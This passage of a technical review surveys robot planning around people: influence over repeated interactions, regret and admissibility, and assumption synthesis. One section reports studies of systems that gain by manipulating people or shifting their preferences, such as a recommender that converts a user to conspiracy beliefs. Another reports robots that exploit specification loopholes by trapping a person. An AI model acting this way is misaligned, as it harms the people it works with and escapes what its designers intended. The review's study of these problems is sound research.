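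*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the idea to people who steer the robot themselves. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025), the robot leads unless both its path conflicts with the one the person prefers and a measure of the person's stubbornness exceeds a threshold. That measure changes over time. Mahmud and colleagues drew on feedback from 20 people but tested the planner in simulation.

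### When influence wears off

Sadigh's car plans as if a driver who brakes today will brake again tomorrow. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* by having the same people meet a car of this type 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car earned more reward the slower the person drove, while the person earned points for making progress. Ten people drove with a wheel and pedals, and 45 others watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass.

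People yielded at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. The drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they had probably learned to deal with this particular car rather than become better drivers.

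Influence lasted longer in the table-carrying task. In a follow-up by Nikolaidis and colleagues, 43 people did the task four times, and everyone who had adopted the robot's way in the first two trials kept to it in the last two. This is probably because they lost nothing by doing so, whereas drivers lost points by yielding to the car. The comparison is rough, since four trials are far fewer than 36, but it suggests that people mainly learn to resist influence that works against them.

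Sagheb and colleagues tried to preserve the robot's influence by making it harder to predict. In their second experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. With the first controller, the drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The second added a reward for keeping people unsure whether the drone was trying to avoid a collision, and in practice the drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. The drone spent significantly less time backing away with the second controller.

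Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, instead have the robot model how people adapt. The person's action depends on the situation $s$ and a hidden strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. A second hidden quantity, $\phi$, governs how that strategy changes in response to the robot, and it can change too:

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t).$$

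$a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. Suppose a driver used to brake when the robot car cut in but has started to accelerate. The robot can treat this as a change in $\phi$ and look for another way to influence the driver, whereas a robot with a fixed model would keep predicting that the driver will brake.

In a driving study, 20 people met each of three cars 60 times. The first used the fixed best-response model, the second added random noise to its actions, and the third used the new framework. All three influenced people at the start, but only the third still did at the end. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, though no fewer than the noisy car on the highway. Participants found it harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more.

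Dragan describes studies in which people coordinated more easily with robots whose first few actions made the rest of the plan obvious. A robot that succeeds by being hard to read gives up this benefit. In a shared workspace, it may also make people less sure that they are safe, and the unpredictable drone received its extra reward for causing that kind of doubt.

### A reason to steer people

These experiments also illustrate a worry from research on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems act in line with people's preferences. A system that models how people react can gain from changing them. Sadigh and colleagues' car merged in front of people to slow them down when it was rewarded for doing so, but it also merged in front of them just to reach its own goal faster. In the 2025 framework, a robot's strategy counts as influential if it raises the robot's reward and changes the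 person's behavior, whether or not the person benefits.

In the follow-up by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the people most likely to adopt the robot's way were those who trusted it more at the start and had less confidence in themselves. This may be what a team needs if the robot's way is better, but otherwise the robot has the most influence over the people least likely to object. If the robot asked them openly, they would at least know that they had a choice.

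The worry becomes more serious when a system can change what people want as well as what they do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this case mainly for recommender systems and chatbots. The person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at time $t$ form a state $\theta_t$, which the system's actions can change. Suppose the system maximises

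$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

so that the person judges each step by the preferences they have at that moment. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores 100. Over three steps the total is already positive, so the system converts him.

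Sadigh's driver is a milder case because the car changes the driver's circumstances but not their reward function. The 2025 framework is closer to Bob's situation. In the drone experiment, the hidden strategy $z$ was the person's reward function, so the general model allows for a robot that gains by changing what someone wants. The experiment does not show that the drone did this.

The planner could remove the robot's incentive to manipulate the person by scoring every plan as though the person's response stayed what it would have been without the robot's influence. In the extended arch game, the robot would then expect to lose a block whether or not it left a spare one, so it would not leave one and would build out of reach, at a penalty of 5. The drawback is that the robot would also lose its reason to do the person a favour by leaving a spare block, which would have carried a total penalty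 of only 2.

A robot still influences people when its planner ignores that influence. Sagheb and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that people may start to drive aggressively around a self-driving car that always yields. Nikolaidis and colleagues found signs of a similar effect when 58 people carried a table with the robot and then had to pass it in a hallway. Of those who had kept to their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. One wrote that the robot would eventually move, "so I stood my ground". The robot had apparently taught some people to hold out in the hallway by giving in during the table task, an effect its planner did not include.

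Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence a person's preferences. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations. For example, using the person's initial preferences as the standard is meant to remove any reason to change them, but it can reward the system for preventing change. If the person already believes in conspiracy theories, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing them conspiracy theories so that they never get the chance to change their mind.

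This is a good argument for modelling influence, but not for letting the robot exploit it freely. The robot that hands over a mug and the car that cuts in use almost the same mathematics to plan around a person's predicted reaction. The robot with the mug maximises the person's comfort, while the car in the fading-influence experiments maximised a reward that fell as the person made progress. A designer can use the same response model to protect the person, for instance by penalising plans that force another driver to brake hard. This doesn't resolve cases where people's interests conflict, such as when a car slows a speeding driver for the sake of everyone else on the road.

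## Leaving room for cooperation without depending on it

A robot that plans around people's reactions, as Sadigh's car does, needs a model of how they will respond. A robot without such a model, and with neither probabilities nor a promise that the person will follow a plan, has two alternatives to assuming the worst. It can minimise regret, the loss from having guessed wrong about the person. Or it can discard the strategies that some other strategy clearly improves on, and choose among the rest according to how much it can still guarantee.

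### The cost of a wrong guess

Regret is the difference between what the robot pays and the least it could have paid against the same behaviour of the person:

$$\mathrm{reg}(s,t) = \mathrm{Val}(s,t) - \min_{s'} \mathrm{Val}(s',t).$$

Muvvala and colleagues applied this idea to robot arms in the paper that introduced the arch game. Their robot picks the strategy that minimizes its largest possible regret, $\min_s \max_t \mathrm{reg}(s,t)$. This is still a worst-case calculation, so it needs no probabilities, but it counts energy wasted instead of energy used.

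In the arch game, the person either would or would not intervene if the robot built near them:

| Where the robot builds | Regret if they would not intervene | Regret if they would | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the person | 1 − 1 = 0 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 2 |
| Out of the person's reach | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 |

The robot builds near the person. If that is a mistake, it wastes 2 units, whereas building out of reach unnecessarily would waste 4.

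Muvvala and colleagues also require the robot's strategy to finish within the energy budget whatever the person does. The budget of 7 is just enough for the robot to build near the person.

The rule uses no probabilities, but in a game like this one, with two options that are each best against one of two possible responses, minimising the largest regret always gives the same choice as treating the responses as equally likely. That is a sensible default for a stranger. But if this person intervenes nine times out of ten, the robot still builds near them, at an average cost of 6.4 instead of 5. The strategy can use what happened earlier in the same task, but not what happened in previous tasks.

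Minimising regret can also, in theory, lead to cooperation. In *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs*, Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin (2010) analyse a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop the game or let it go on. In the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own), the game stops at once and the players receive penalties of 5 and 7. If both minimise regret and expect the other to do the same, they keep going and receive penalties of 1 and 3. The robot's planner minimises regret but does not assume that the person does too.

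### Why regret takes so much memory

The cooperative and adversarial planners can work out the best action from the current state alone, but regret also depends on the opportunities the robot has already passed up. In an example from Filiot and colleagues, a player chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs either 0 or 4. On its own, the gamble is better because its largest regret is 4 − 3 = 1, compared with 3 − 0 = 3 for the certain cost. But if the player had earlier turned down a route that might have cost nothing, the gamble's largest regret would be 4, while the certain cost's would still be 3, so the certain cost would be the better choice.

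The planner therefore has to keep track of the past. Muvvala and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Filiot and colleagues that works as follows:

1. It unrolls the game into a larger graph in which each state also records the energy used so far. A branch ends when the task is complete or the budget runs out.
2. For each action on a branch, it computes the lowest total the robot could have reached by doing something else at that point, with the person's full help.
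3. At the end of each branch, it compares the energy used with the best of these alternatives. The excess is the regret.
4. It runs the usual adversarial sweeps on the regrets.

The second step assumes a person who obstructs the robot on the path it took but would have helped it on every other path. A strategy $t$ can specify exactly this behaviour, odd as it looks, and this is the case in which the robot's regret is greatest.

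The unrolled graph is far larger than the original game. For the arch task on a real arm, which starts from 48,843 states, Muvvala and colleagues report:

| Energy budget | States in the final graph | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 405 | 6.1 |
| 14 | 5.5 million | 622 | 12.1 |
| 18 | 10.5 million | 898 | 21.9 |

A larger budget lets the robot give the person more chances to cooperate, but it also makes the robot's strategy harder to compute.

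Muvvala and Lahijanian reduced memory use with decision diagrams, the compact graphs that made larger adversarial games solvable. At a budget of 35, their method needed at most 860 megabytes, while listing the states took more than 9 gigabytes. It also handled six objects, whereas the older program ran out of memory with more than three.

### What the robot arm did

The robot arm was following a regret-minimising strategy when it used 6 units of energy on an arch instead of 4 because a person had moved a support. Its budget was 10, so it had enough energy to give the person a chance to cooperate and still finish the arch elsewhere. Muvvala and colleagues describe a general pattern in which the robot starts out optimistic and turns pessimistic once the person disrupts the work.

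Another of their runs shows that the change need not be permanent. The robot had a budget of 20 units to arrange three blocks in a line, which would take 12 units out of the person's reach but only 2 near a helpful person. The person disturbed the blocks, and the robot moved its work out of reach. Then the person intervened again, but this time left the near side in a state that made the line easy to complete, so the robot finished there. A robot that ruled out cooperation after one bad experience would have missed this much easier option.

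A regret-minimising robot does not always begin near the person. In a demonstration by Muvvala and Lahijanian, the robot had to spell "ARIA LAB" with lettered boxes and began on the side away from the person. The person then moved the R in a way that allowed the robot to finish.

### Strategies that nothing improves on

Minimising regret does not help in the pending region, where the task is possible but the robot cannot guarantee it. Filiot and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case regret is finite exactly when a winning strategy exists. So a robot that minimises regret has no more reason to act in the pending region than one that plans for an adversary.

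Admissibility, which does apply there, rests on dominance. Strategy $s_1$ dominates $s_2$ if

$$\mathrm{Val}(s_1,t) \le \mathrm{Val}(s_2,t) \ \text{ for every } t \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Val}(s_1,t) < \mathrm{Val}(s_2,t) \ \text{ for at least one } t.$$

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Suppose the robot has to pick up a box that a person might move first. It could grasp the box properly or from the side, which never works. The proper grasp dominates the sideways one because it does no worse whatever the person does, and it succeeds if the person leaves the box alone. It dominates giving up for the same reason.

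*Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) proves that an admissible strategy always exists, even without any assumption about what the person wants. In one example, the robot has no winning strategy because a person can keep moving blocks back to their starting positions, but with an admissible strategy it keeps trying to build its arch.

But dominance excludes very little. Muvvala and colleagues show that a strategy is admissible exactly when, at each of the robot's decisions, it meets one of these conditions:

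- With the person's help, it could still finish for less than the robot can guarantee at that point.
- It costs exactly the guaranteed amount whatever the person does, and no strategy with the same guarantee offers a chance of paying less.

Building near the person meets the first condition, because it might cost 1 and the robot can guarantee no better than 5. Building out of reach meets the second. Both are admissible, so the robot cannot choose between them in the arch game by dominance alone.

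Admissibility narrows the robot's choices even less in the pending region, where the guaranteed cost is infinite and any strategy with some chance of success is therefore admissible. Muvvala and Lahijanian point out that a robot may do nothing any finite number of times before it reaches for a block and still play admissibly. This is possible because some conceivable person would help only after exactly that delay.

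Admissible strategies can also be reckless. In another example from *Beyond Winning Strategies*, the robot is certain to complete its task if it places a box on its own side of the table. Carrying the box to the person's side takes less energy if the person helps, but the person could also put it in a forbidden place and make the task impossible to complete. Carrying it over is still admissible because of the possible energy saving. In the demonstration the person did help, but the robot had given up guaranteed success to save energy.

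Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian respond with admissible winning strategies, which never leave the winning region once they enter it. This requirement rules out carrying the box to the person's side. But it doesn't determine which side the robot uses in the arch game, because with a budget of 7 the robot can finish the arch on either side.

### A rule for each region

In *Admissibility Over Winning*, Muvvala and Lahijanian narrow the choice further with what they call admissibly rational strategies. The rule depends on where the robot is:

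- **In the winning region**, the robot minimises its worst-case cost. If several strategies tie, it takes the one that would cost least with the person's help.
- **In the pending region**, it looks for safe moves that keep the goal reachable. A move is safe if the robot can then stay out of the losing region whatever the person does. The planner also requires each move to lower the cooperative value, which stops the robot from idling.
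- **If no such move exists**, it assumes that the person is not bent on failure. The planner deletes the human moves that lead straight into the losing region and minimises the worst case over the rest.

In noughts and crosses, a robot whose task is "win or draw" can guarantee success, but an ordinary winning strategy may achieve only a draw. An admissibly rational robot also guarantees at least a draw, but the tie-break makes it prefer, among the moves that do so, those that could win quickly if the opponent makes a mistake.

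The last rule is the one rule that assumes any goodwill. It assumes only that the person won't make the one irreversible move. They may still get in the way, undo the robot's work or ignore it entirely.

### A block the person can put out of reach

Muvvala and Lahijanian's pick-and-place example, in which a person can move an essential block beyond the arm's reach, uses all of the pending-region rules. Three blocks lie on a table with two areas where the person can move objects, and the unreachable spot is in the second area. The robot must dry one particular block at either of two drying spots, one in each area, and then complete one of two arrangements, both of which need the dried block.

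At the start, the robot has neither a winning strategy nor a safe move that makes progress, since the person could put the essential block in the unreachable spot at any moment. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes that the person won't do that, goes to the essential block and grasps it.
2. With the block in its gripper, it can prevent permanent failure, so it switches to the safe rule.
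3. It takes the block to the drying spot in the first area, from which the person cannot move it to the unreachable spot.
4. It waits for chances to complete the arrangement in that area. The person can delay this forever but can no longer make it impossible.

So the robot relies on the person's cooperation for only one step, which it uses to make further cooperation unnecessary. This plan would be hard to improve without knowing something about the person.

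The same rule also permits worse behaviour. At the start, the robot could go to a different block first, on the chance that the person will take the essential one to a drying spot. Muvvala and Lahijanian acknowledge that robots can become overly optimistic when no safe option exists, and leave this problem for future work.

Their other noughts-and-crosses task shows the problem. Only a win counts as success, so a draw is as bad as a defeat, and no strategy guarantees a win. When the robot moves first, it still places its marks sensibly. When the opponent moves first, the robot can reach positions from which it cannot force a win even against the more forgiving opponent it assumes. Every remaining move then has the same infinite worst case, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them and can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. Changing the task to "win or draw" fixes this, so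 a designer can cause reckless play just by writing too strict a specification.

These strategies at least take much less computation than regret, because they need only repeated sweeps over the states and no record of the energy used. The pick-and-place game has 22,545 states once combined with the task, and each calculation took less than 25 seconds.

### Two answers to the arch game

The arch game starts in the winning region, so an admissibly rational robot compares the worst-case costs, which are 7 near the person and 5 out of reach, and builds out of reach, as the adversarial planner does. The possible cost of 1 near the person would matter only if the worst cases were tied. A robot that minimises regret builds near the person instead.

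Changing the cost of an intervention shows where the two rules part. The table assumes that the budget covers every outcome and leaves the other costs in the game as they were:

| Energy if the person intervenes | Largest regret of building near | Robot that minimises regret | Admissibly rational robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | Builds near | Builds near |
| 7 | 2 | Builds near | Builds out of reach |
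| 10 | 5 | Builds out of reach | Builds out of reach |

In the winning region, the admissibly rational robot gives the person a chance to cooperate only when doing so does not make its worst case worse. The regret-minimising robot accepts some risk, as long as it could lose less by wrongly trusting the person than by wrongly avoiding them. Its choice switches at an intervention cost of 9, where either mistake would waste 4 units.

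Each rule limits a different loss. Building out of reach gives the robot the lowest energy use it can guarantee, which makes sense if it needs the rest of its battery for another job. Building near limits how much energy it can waste by misjudging the person, which suits a robot with energy to spare and colleagues who usually leave its blocks alone.

The admissibly rational robot is most cautious where success is certain. It won't risk 2 units of energy on the person's goodwill in the arch game, yet it risks the whole task on it in the pick-and-place game, where it has no guarantee to lose. A designer might reasonably want a robot that also takes small risks in the winning region. For future work, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian suggest minimising regret among admissible strategies that never give up a guaranteed success. They present this as a way to make robots more risk-averse, but in the arch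 game it would make the robot build near, unlike the admissibly rational rule, because both sides of the table keep success certain and building near has the lower regret.

### Untested on people

Gitelson and colleagues object that admissibility-based methods commit the robot to a fixed strategy computed in advance. A fixed strategy can still respond to the person's actions, as the pick-and-place robot shows. But the objection is reasonable in the pending region, because admissibility doesn't require the robot to learn from failure. In the grid game where two agents want different diagonals, a robot could keep trying for its own diagonal forever and remain admissible, since the person might still give way at any step.

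None of the papers on these two rules reports a study with participants. The runs on robot arms demonstrate particular sequences of moves, so they show that the strategies work as designed but not how often people would help. Muvvala and colleagues call the regret-minimising robot's behaviour more intuitive and human-like, and Muvvala and Lahijanian say something similar about admissibly rational strategies, but these are their own impressions. It is also unclear whether people would recognise the chance to cooperate, since a robot that builds an arch beside someone hasn't told them that leaving the blocks alone would help.

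## Asking the person for cooperation only when it is needed

The simplest way for a robot to get someone to leave its blocks alone is to ask. But every request interrupts the person, so the robot should first work out the least it needs from them. Designers have mostly written the assumptions behind a guarantee by hand, such as the cap of five interventions in the cup-stacking game. This is difficult because a robot may be able to make a carelessly written assumption fail.

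### Assumptions that the robot can break

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that has to patrol two rooms joined by a door it cannot open. The designer assumes that the door will always open again at some point, since otherwise no strategy exists, and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they let the robot meet its specification without ever patrolling. The robot can walk up to the closed door and stand there forever. One assumption then fails if the door opens and the other fails if it stays shut, and the robot only has to patrol if both hold.

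The same thing can happen to a person. In another example, the robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which may be a human. When the two are in adjacent cells, neither may step towards the other. They could block each other indefinitely, so the designer assumes that the obstacle eventually moves off if they stay adjacent for a long time. When the obstacle stood in a corner, the robot produced by the standard algorithm often went to trap it there instead of going to its goal. A trapped obstacle cannot move off, so the assumption fails and the robot has no further obligations.

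The algorithm does this because it accepts any way of making the specification true. Loopholes can be numerous and hard to find, so adding an exception for each would be laborious. Without the assumptions, the robot has no strategy.

Ehlers and colleagues instead require the strategy to be cooperative, meaning that at every point of every run, some continuation must remain in which the assumptions hold and the robot does its job. They change the algorithm in two ways:

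- It discards robot moves that leave the other side with no legal move.
- Wherever the robot waits, a path to further progress must exist, and every assumption must still be able to come true.

The resulting robot may corner someone for a while but has to let them out. On the small grid, the whole computation took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8. On a 32-by-32 maze with a door, it took 464 seconds instead of 28, which is slow but tolerable for a calculation done in advance.

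### Degrees of cooperation

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) turns this single requirement into a scale. A system can enforce its guarantees or only keep them possible at every point, and it can treat the assumptions in either way too. Combining such requirements gives 128 possibilities, but many are equivalent, which leaves 15 distinct levels, including one that requires nothing.

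The paper's example is an IT company that promises to respond whenever a customer's computer breaks, either by delivering a new computer or by sending a technician who repairs the old one and brings free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way eventually clears, but the company can block the road itself.

| What the company does | Its promise | The assumptions |
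| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | Broken, but excused | Cannot hold |
| Blocks the road but supplies printing materials | Kept if the computer recovers by itself | Cannot hold |
| Sends the technician and leaves the road clear | Kept if the assumptions hold | Can hold |
| Delivers new computers but blocks the road | Always kept | Cannot hold |
| Delivers new computers and leaves the road clear | Always kept | Can hold |

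An ordinary synthesis algorithm could return any of the five, since all of them satisfy the contract, but the last is the best. The third and fourth cannot be ranked against each other, because one does more for the assumptions and the other more for the promise, so a designer has to decide which matters more. The algorithm by Bloem and colleagues finds a strategy at the highest achievable level, and the strategy moves up a level during the task if the other side's behaviour allows it. The algorithm's computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. The patrol-robot method covers only one level and a restricted class of specifications, but its computing time is at worst singly exponential.

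Both methods stop a robot from working against the person it relies on. But the designer still has to guess what to assume, and nobody tells the person what those assumptions are.

### Asking a driver to take over

Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) compute the assumptions as well, for a car that drives itself with a human driver as the fallback. They argue in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* that full manual control burdens the operator too much, but that some human control is desirable. A separate advisory program signals when the driver should take over.

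Sadigh sets four requirements in a dissertation that gives the full method. The advisory program must decide from what has already happened, without predictions. It must alert the driver at least $T$ steps before a possible failure, where $T$ is the driver's response time. The car must drive correctly until the alert and for $T-1$ steps after it. The burden of the alerts should be as small as possible.

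The software first searches for a winning strategy for the car. If one exists, the car never needs the driver. If none exists, the other traffic must have a strategy that forces the car to fail, and the software represents that strategy as a graph. In some of the graph's states the car has no permitted move left, and in others it is caught in a loop where it never makes the required progress. The software then looks for a set of traffic moves without which the car could not reach any of these states. The assumption is that none of these moves happens, and the advisory program alerts the driver as soon as one does.

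Usually several sets would work. The software picks the cheapest with a minimum cut, a standard algorithm for separating two parts of a graph by removing edges with the lowest total weight. Each move away from the danger zone has the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{pen} \cdot \ell}{c},$$

where $c$ is the number of moves the traffic could legally make at that point, $\ell$ is the number of steps to the nearest failure, and pen is a penalty set by the designer. If all legal moves are equally likely, $1/c$ is the probability of this one. The distance $\ell$ is included because an early handover keeps the driver at the wheel for longer.

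In Sadigh's example, car A must follow car B without losing sight of it, and car C can get in the way. With a response time of one step, the software found three combinations of moves by B and C from the starting position that should trigger an alert. As long as none of them occurs, car A provably meets its specification.

The weights leave out the probability of reaching a state, so they do not quite measure how often the driver hears an alert. In a made-up example, a failure requires an unlikely move four steps before it, one of ten legal moves, and then one of two legal moves two steps before it. With a penalty of 0.1, alerting at the first move has a weight of $0.1 \times 4/10 = 0.04$ and alerting at the second has a weight of $0.1 \times 2/2 = 0.1$, so the software chooses the first, which has the lower weight. But alerting at the second would bother the driver less often, because that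 move matters only after the first has happened.

The guarantee also covers the car only until the driver has had time to respond, and doesn't cover how well the driver copes afterwards. On returning control to the car, Sadigh suggests only that the advisory program could signal when the car can drive itself again.

### Advice during a shared task

At a workbench, a robot can usually ask for much less than a takeover. *Follow my Advice* (Schuppe, Torre and colleagues, 2023) describes software that looks for the weakest sufficient assumptions about the person's behaviour. Assumptions are sufficient if the robot completes its task when the person meets them, and the weakest ones rule out as little as possible. If a robot is building an arch within someone's reach, it would be sufficient for the person never to touch the blocks. It may also be sufficient for them to leave the supports alone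 while the robot fetches the top block, which lets them use everything else on the table.

Schuppe and colleagues model the task as a stochastic game, compute the assumptions from the game, and turn them into advice that the robot gives the person as they work. They also tried the approach with people in an online study.

Gitelson and colleagues object to this advice, as they do to admissible strategies, because the robot's strategy is fixed in advance. A person may have a different way of doing the job that would suit the robot just as well if it adjusted, but a robot with a fixed strategy asks the person to change instead.

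### Constraints in place of a strategy

Gitelson and colleagues therefore give the robot a strategy template, a short list of constraints that infinitely many strategies satisfy. They compute one template for the robot and another for the person, with three kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it requires | A possible example for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe action | Never take this action | Putting an essential block where the robot cannot reach it |
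| Co-live action | Take this action only finitely often | Taking blocks from an arch that has to stay up |
| Live group | If the opportunity keeps returning, keep taking at least one of these actions | Handing a block back or putting it down on the table |

Two properties link the templates. First, every run in which the robot's task succeeds also satisfies the person's template, so the template allows all helpful behaviour, and a person who permanently violates it makes the task fail. Second, the task succeeds whenever the person follows their template and the robot follows any strategy that fits its own.

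*Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026), by a co-author of the robot study, gives the theory behind this. Nayak wants assumptions to be sufficient, implementable and permissive. An assumption is implementable if the robot cannot make it false, as it could in the door and cornered-obstacle examples. The templates are implementable because they constrain only the person's own choices. For instance, a live group requires a move only if the person keeps getting the chance to make it. An assumption is permissive if it loses no cooperative run, which is the first of the two properties above.

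The algorithm first finds every state from which the task could still succeed with full cooperation, which is the winning and pending regions together. Any human action that leaves this set is unsafe. The algorithm then finds the states that the task allows to be visited only finitely often and marks the actions leading into them as co-live. Finally, it works backwards from the goal and forms live groups from the actions that lead closer to it. More complicated tasks need conditional live groups, which apply only if some other situation also keeps recurring. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, although the game can be very large.

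More permissive contracts make a practical difference, at least between machines. Nayak tested a tool that lets two simulated factory robots negotiate what each needs from the other. It reported no solution for 1.67% of 120 layouts, and it is proven to report this only when no solution exists. An earlier tool with more restrictive contracts reported no solution for 36.67%. A robot cannot negotiate like this with a person whose task it doesn't know, so it has to adapt to the person and ask for cooperation.

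### When the robot adapts and when it speaks

In the Gitelson and colleagues grid game, a robot arm and a person take turns to place or remove blocks on a three-by-three board. The robot's task is

$$G\,F(\text{adj} \wedge \text{major}),$$

where "adj" means that no two blocks are side by side and "major" that at least four cells are full. $G\,F$ means "again and again, forever". The person privately wants to keep filling a diagonal.

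Only two kinds of layout satisfy the robot. In the first, the blocks fill the middle cell of each side. In the second, they fill at least four of the five cells at the corners and centre. The second kind can contain a diagonal, so it can satisfy both the robot and the person. A robot committed to the first kind would get stuck, because the person would keep filling the centre.

The robot adapts by choosing at random among the actions its template allows. If the person keeps undoing its work, the game returns to an earlier state, where the robot may try something else. This adaptation is limited because the robot does not model what the person wants, and it may repeat a useless move several times before it finds a better one. But it needs no data about people, and it does not keep to one plan forever, which an admissible strategy may do.

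If adapting isn't enough, the robot speaks to the person. It always warns them about any unsafe action available to them. For the other two kinds of constraint, it tracks how often the person violates them and makes requests while that frequency is above a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.07$, for example, it makes no requests until the violation rate exceeds 7%.

The threshold is necessary because co-live actions and live groups concern long-run behavior. Someone who has removed the same block fifty times could still stop tomorrow, so no finite record proves that they have broken the template. The designer therefore has to decide when the robot should ask for cooperation, although the mathematics determines what it should ask for.

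On the real arm, the game had about 7,000 states, and the software computed both templates in about 6 seconds. The robot displayed its requests on a screen, such as a suggestion to remove the block in the centre or in a particular corner. The demonstration showed that the method runs on hardware, but it didn't measure how people reacted to the requests.

### Soup for two

Gitelson and colleagues took their measurements in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make soup. Each cook had a recipe that the other didn't know, and the robot had to keep producing soups that fitted its own recipe. The game had about 68,000 states, and the templates took around 3 minutes to compute. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 0.10 and ran each setting ten times, ending each run when the cooks had delivered ten soups or made 500 moves.

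| Recipes | Robot's soup | Partner's soup | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 3 onions | 3 onions | Every soup suited both, and the robot made no requests |
| Compatible | At least 2 onions | At most 2 onions | The partner always got their soup; the robot got its own more than 70% of the time, and both succeeded up to 95% of the time with more requests |
| Incompatible | 3 onions | 2 onions | The cooks took turns, with about half the soups for each at a threshold of 0.07 |

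The identical recipes give the method its strongest support. The cooks could start in different ways and still coordinate without speaking, whereas Gitelson and colleagues expect that a robot with a fixed strategy would have given advice. With compatible recipes, only a soup with exactly two onions suits both cooks, and in this case the requests helped.

Incompatible recipes are a harder case, because every soup made for one cook is one the other didn't want. As the threshold $\alpha$ rose, the robot asked for cooperation less readily and the partner got more of the soups. Whoever sets $\alpha$ therefore also decides how the soups are divided. The formal guarantee doesn't determine this split, because the robot would still get its soup "again and again" if it got one in a thousand.

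The partner in these runs was a program that chose its actions with fixed probabilities, so the runs did not test whether a person would resent being told what to cook or misunderstand the request. The guarantee also assumes that the person eventually does what the robot asks. This is a much weaker assumption than a joint plan requires, since the person may do as they like for any finite time.

### What the robot would ask for in the arch game

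The answer depends on the robot's energy budget. Applying Nayak's rules to the arch game by hand gives:

| Version of the game | Where the robot may build | What it needs from the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget of 7 | Either side | Nothing |
| Budget of 6 | Either side | No intervention if it builds near them |
| Budget of 4 | Near the person only | No intervention |
| No budget, and the person can reach both sides and keep removing blocks | Either side | To leave the blocks alone for long enough at some point |

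With the original budget of 7, the robot finishes the task whatever happens, so it has no reason to speak. It also has no preference between the two sides, because the templates record only whether the task succeeds, not how much energy it takes. Asking the person to leave the blocks alone could save the robot up to 6 units of energy, but the robot doesn't need this to finish the task.

A budget of 4 is too small for the robot to build out of reach, and if it builds near the person, a single intervention would ruin the task. Intervening is therefore an unsafe action, and the robot warns the person as soon as they are able to intervene. In the last version, the robot starts work silently and asks for cooperation only if the person keeps taking blocks away.

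With a budget of 6, the robot would certainly succeed by building out of the person's reach. But its template also allows building near the person, because that could succeed too. A robot that chooses at random may go there and then have to ask the person to keep their hands off. The template restricts the person as little as the task allows, but it doesn't minimize how much the robot relies on them. A designer could fix this by having the robot use a winning strategy wherever one exists and turn to templates only in the pending region.

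### The burden of being asked

Asking a person to cooperate is more open than steering them through the robot's movements, but it takes their attention, and they may not respond. In the user study in *HARPS* (2021), where people helped a robot find and capture a target, participants answered only about half of the robot's questions. Even so, the robot captured its target in 77.8% to 97.2% of runs with a person, depending on how the two could communicate, compared with 47.5% on its own. However, people could well comply less often when asked to give up a block they want to use, because that is harder than answering a question.

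How much a missed request matters depends on the type of constraint. A person who heeds every second request indefinitely satisfies a live group, which requires only that they keep cooperating from time to time. That isn't enough for a co-live action, which they must eventually stop taking altogether. For an unsafe action, a single lapse can make the task fail, so the robot should save its most insistent requests for these actions.

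Gitelson and colleagues' rule for these actions could be tiresome, though, because their robot gives a warning whenever an unsafe action is available, whether or not the person shows any sign of taking it. In Muvvala and Lahijanian's pick-and-place game, the person could hear the same warning turn after turn until the robot had secured the essential block. One warning at the start would be enough for most people. The robot could also reduce the need for warnings by grasping that block first, as it did under the admissible strategy.

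The requests also go in only one direction, on a screen that people can only obey or ignore. Participants had more freedom in the user study for *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025). The researchers told them to imagine being fairly busy with their own tasks at home while a robot assembled a toy car with their occasional help. They could accept or refuse a request, offer to do a step themselves, propose splitting the work differently, or say nothing. People's replies can also give the robot useful information. In the extended arch game, if a person could reply "I need that block", the robot would have the one fact it needs to conclude that leaving them a spare is worth the energy.

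## Assistive robots that share control with their user

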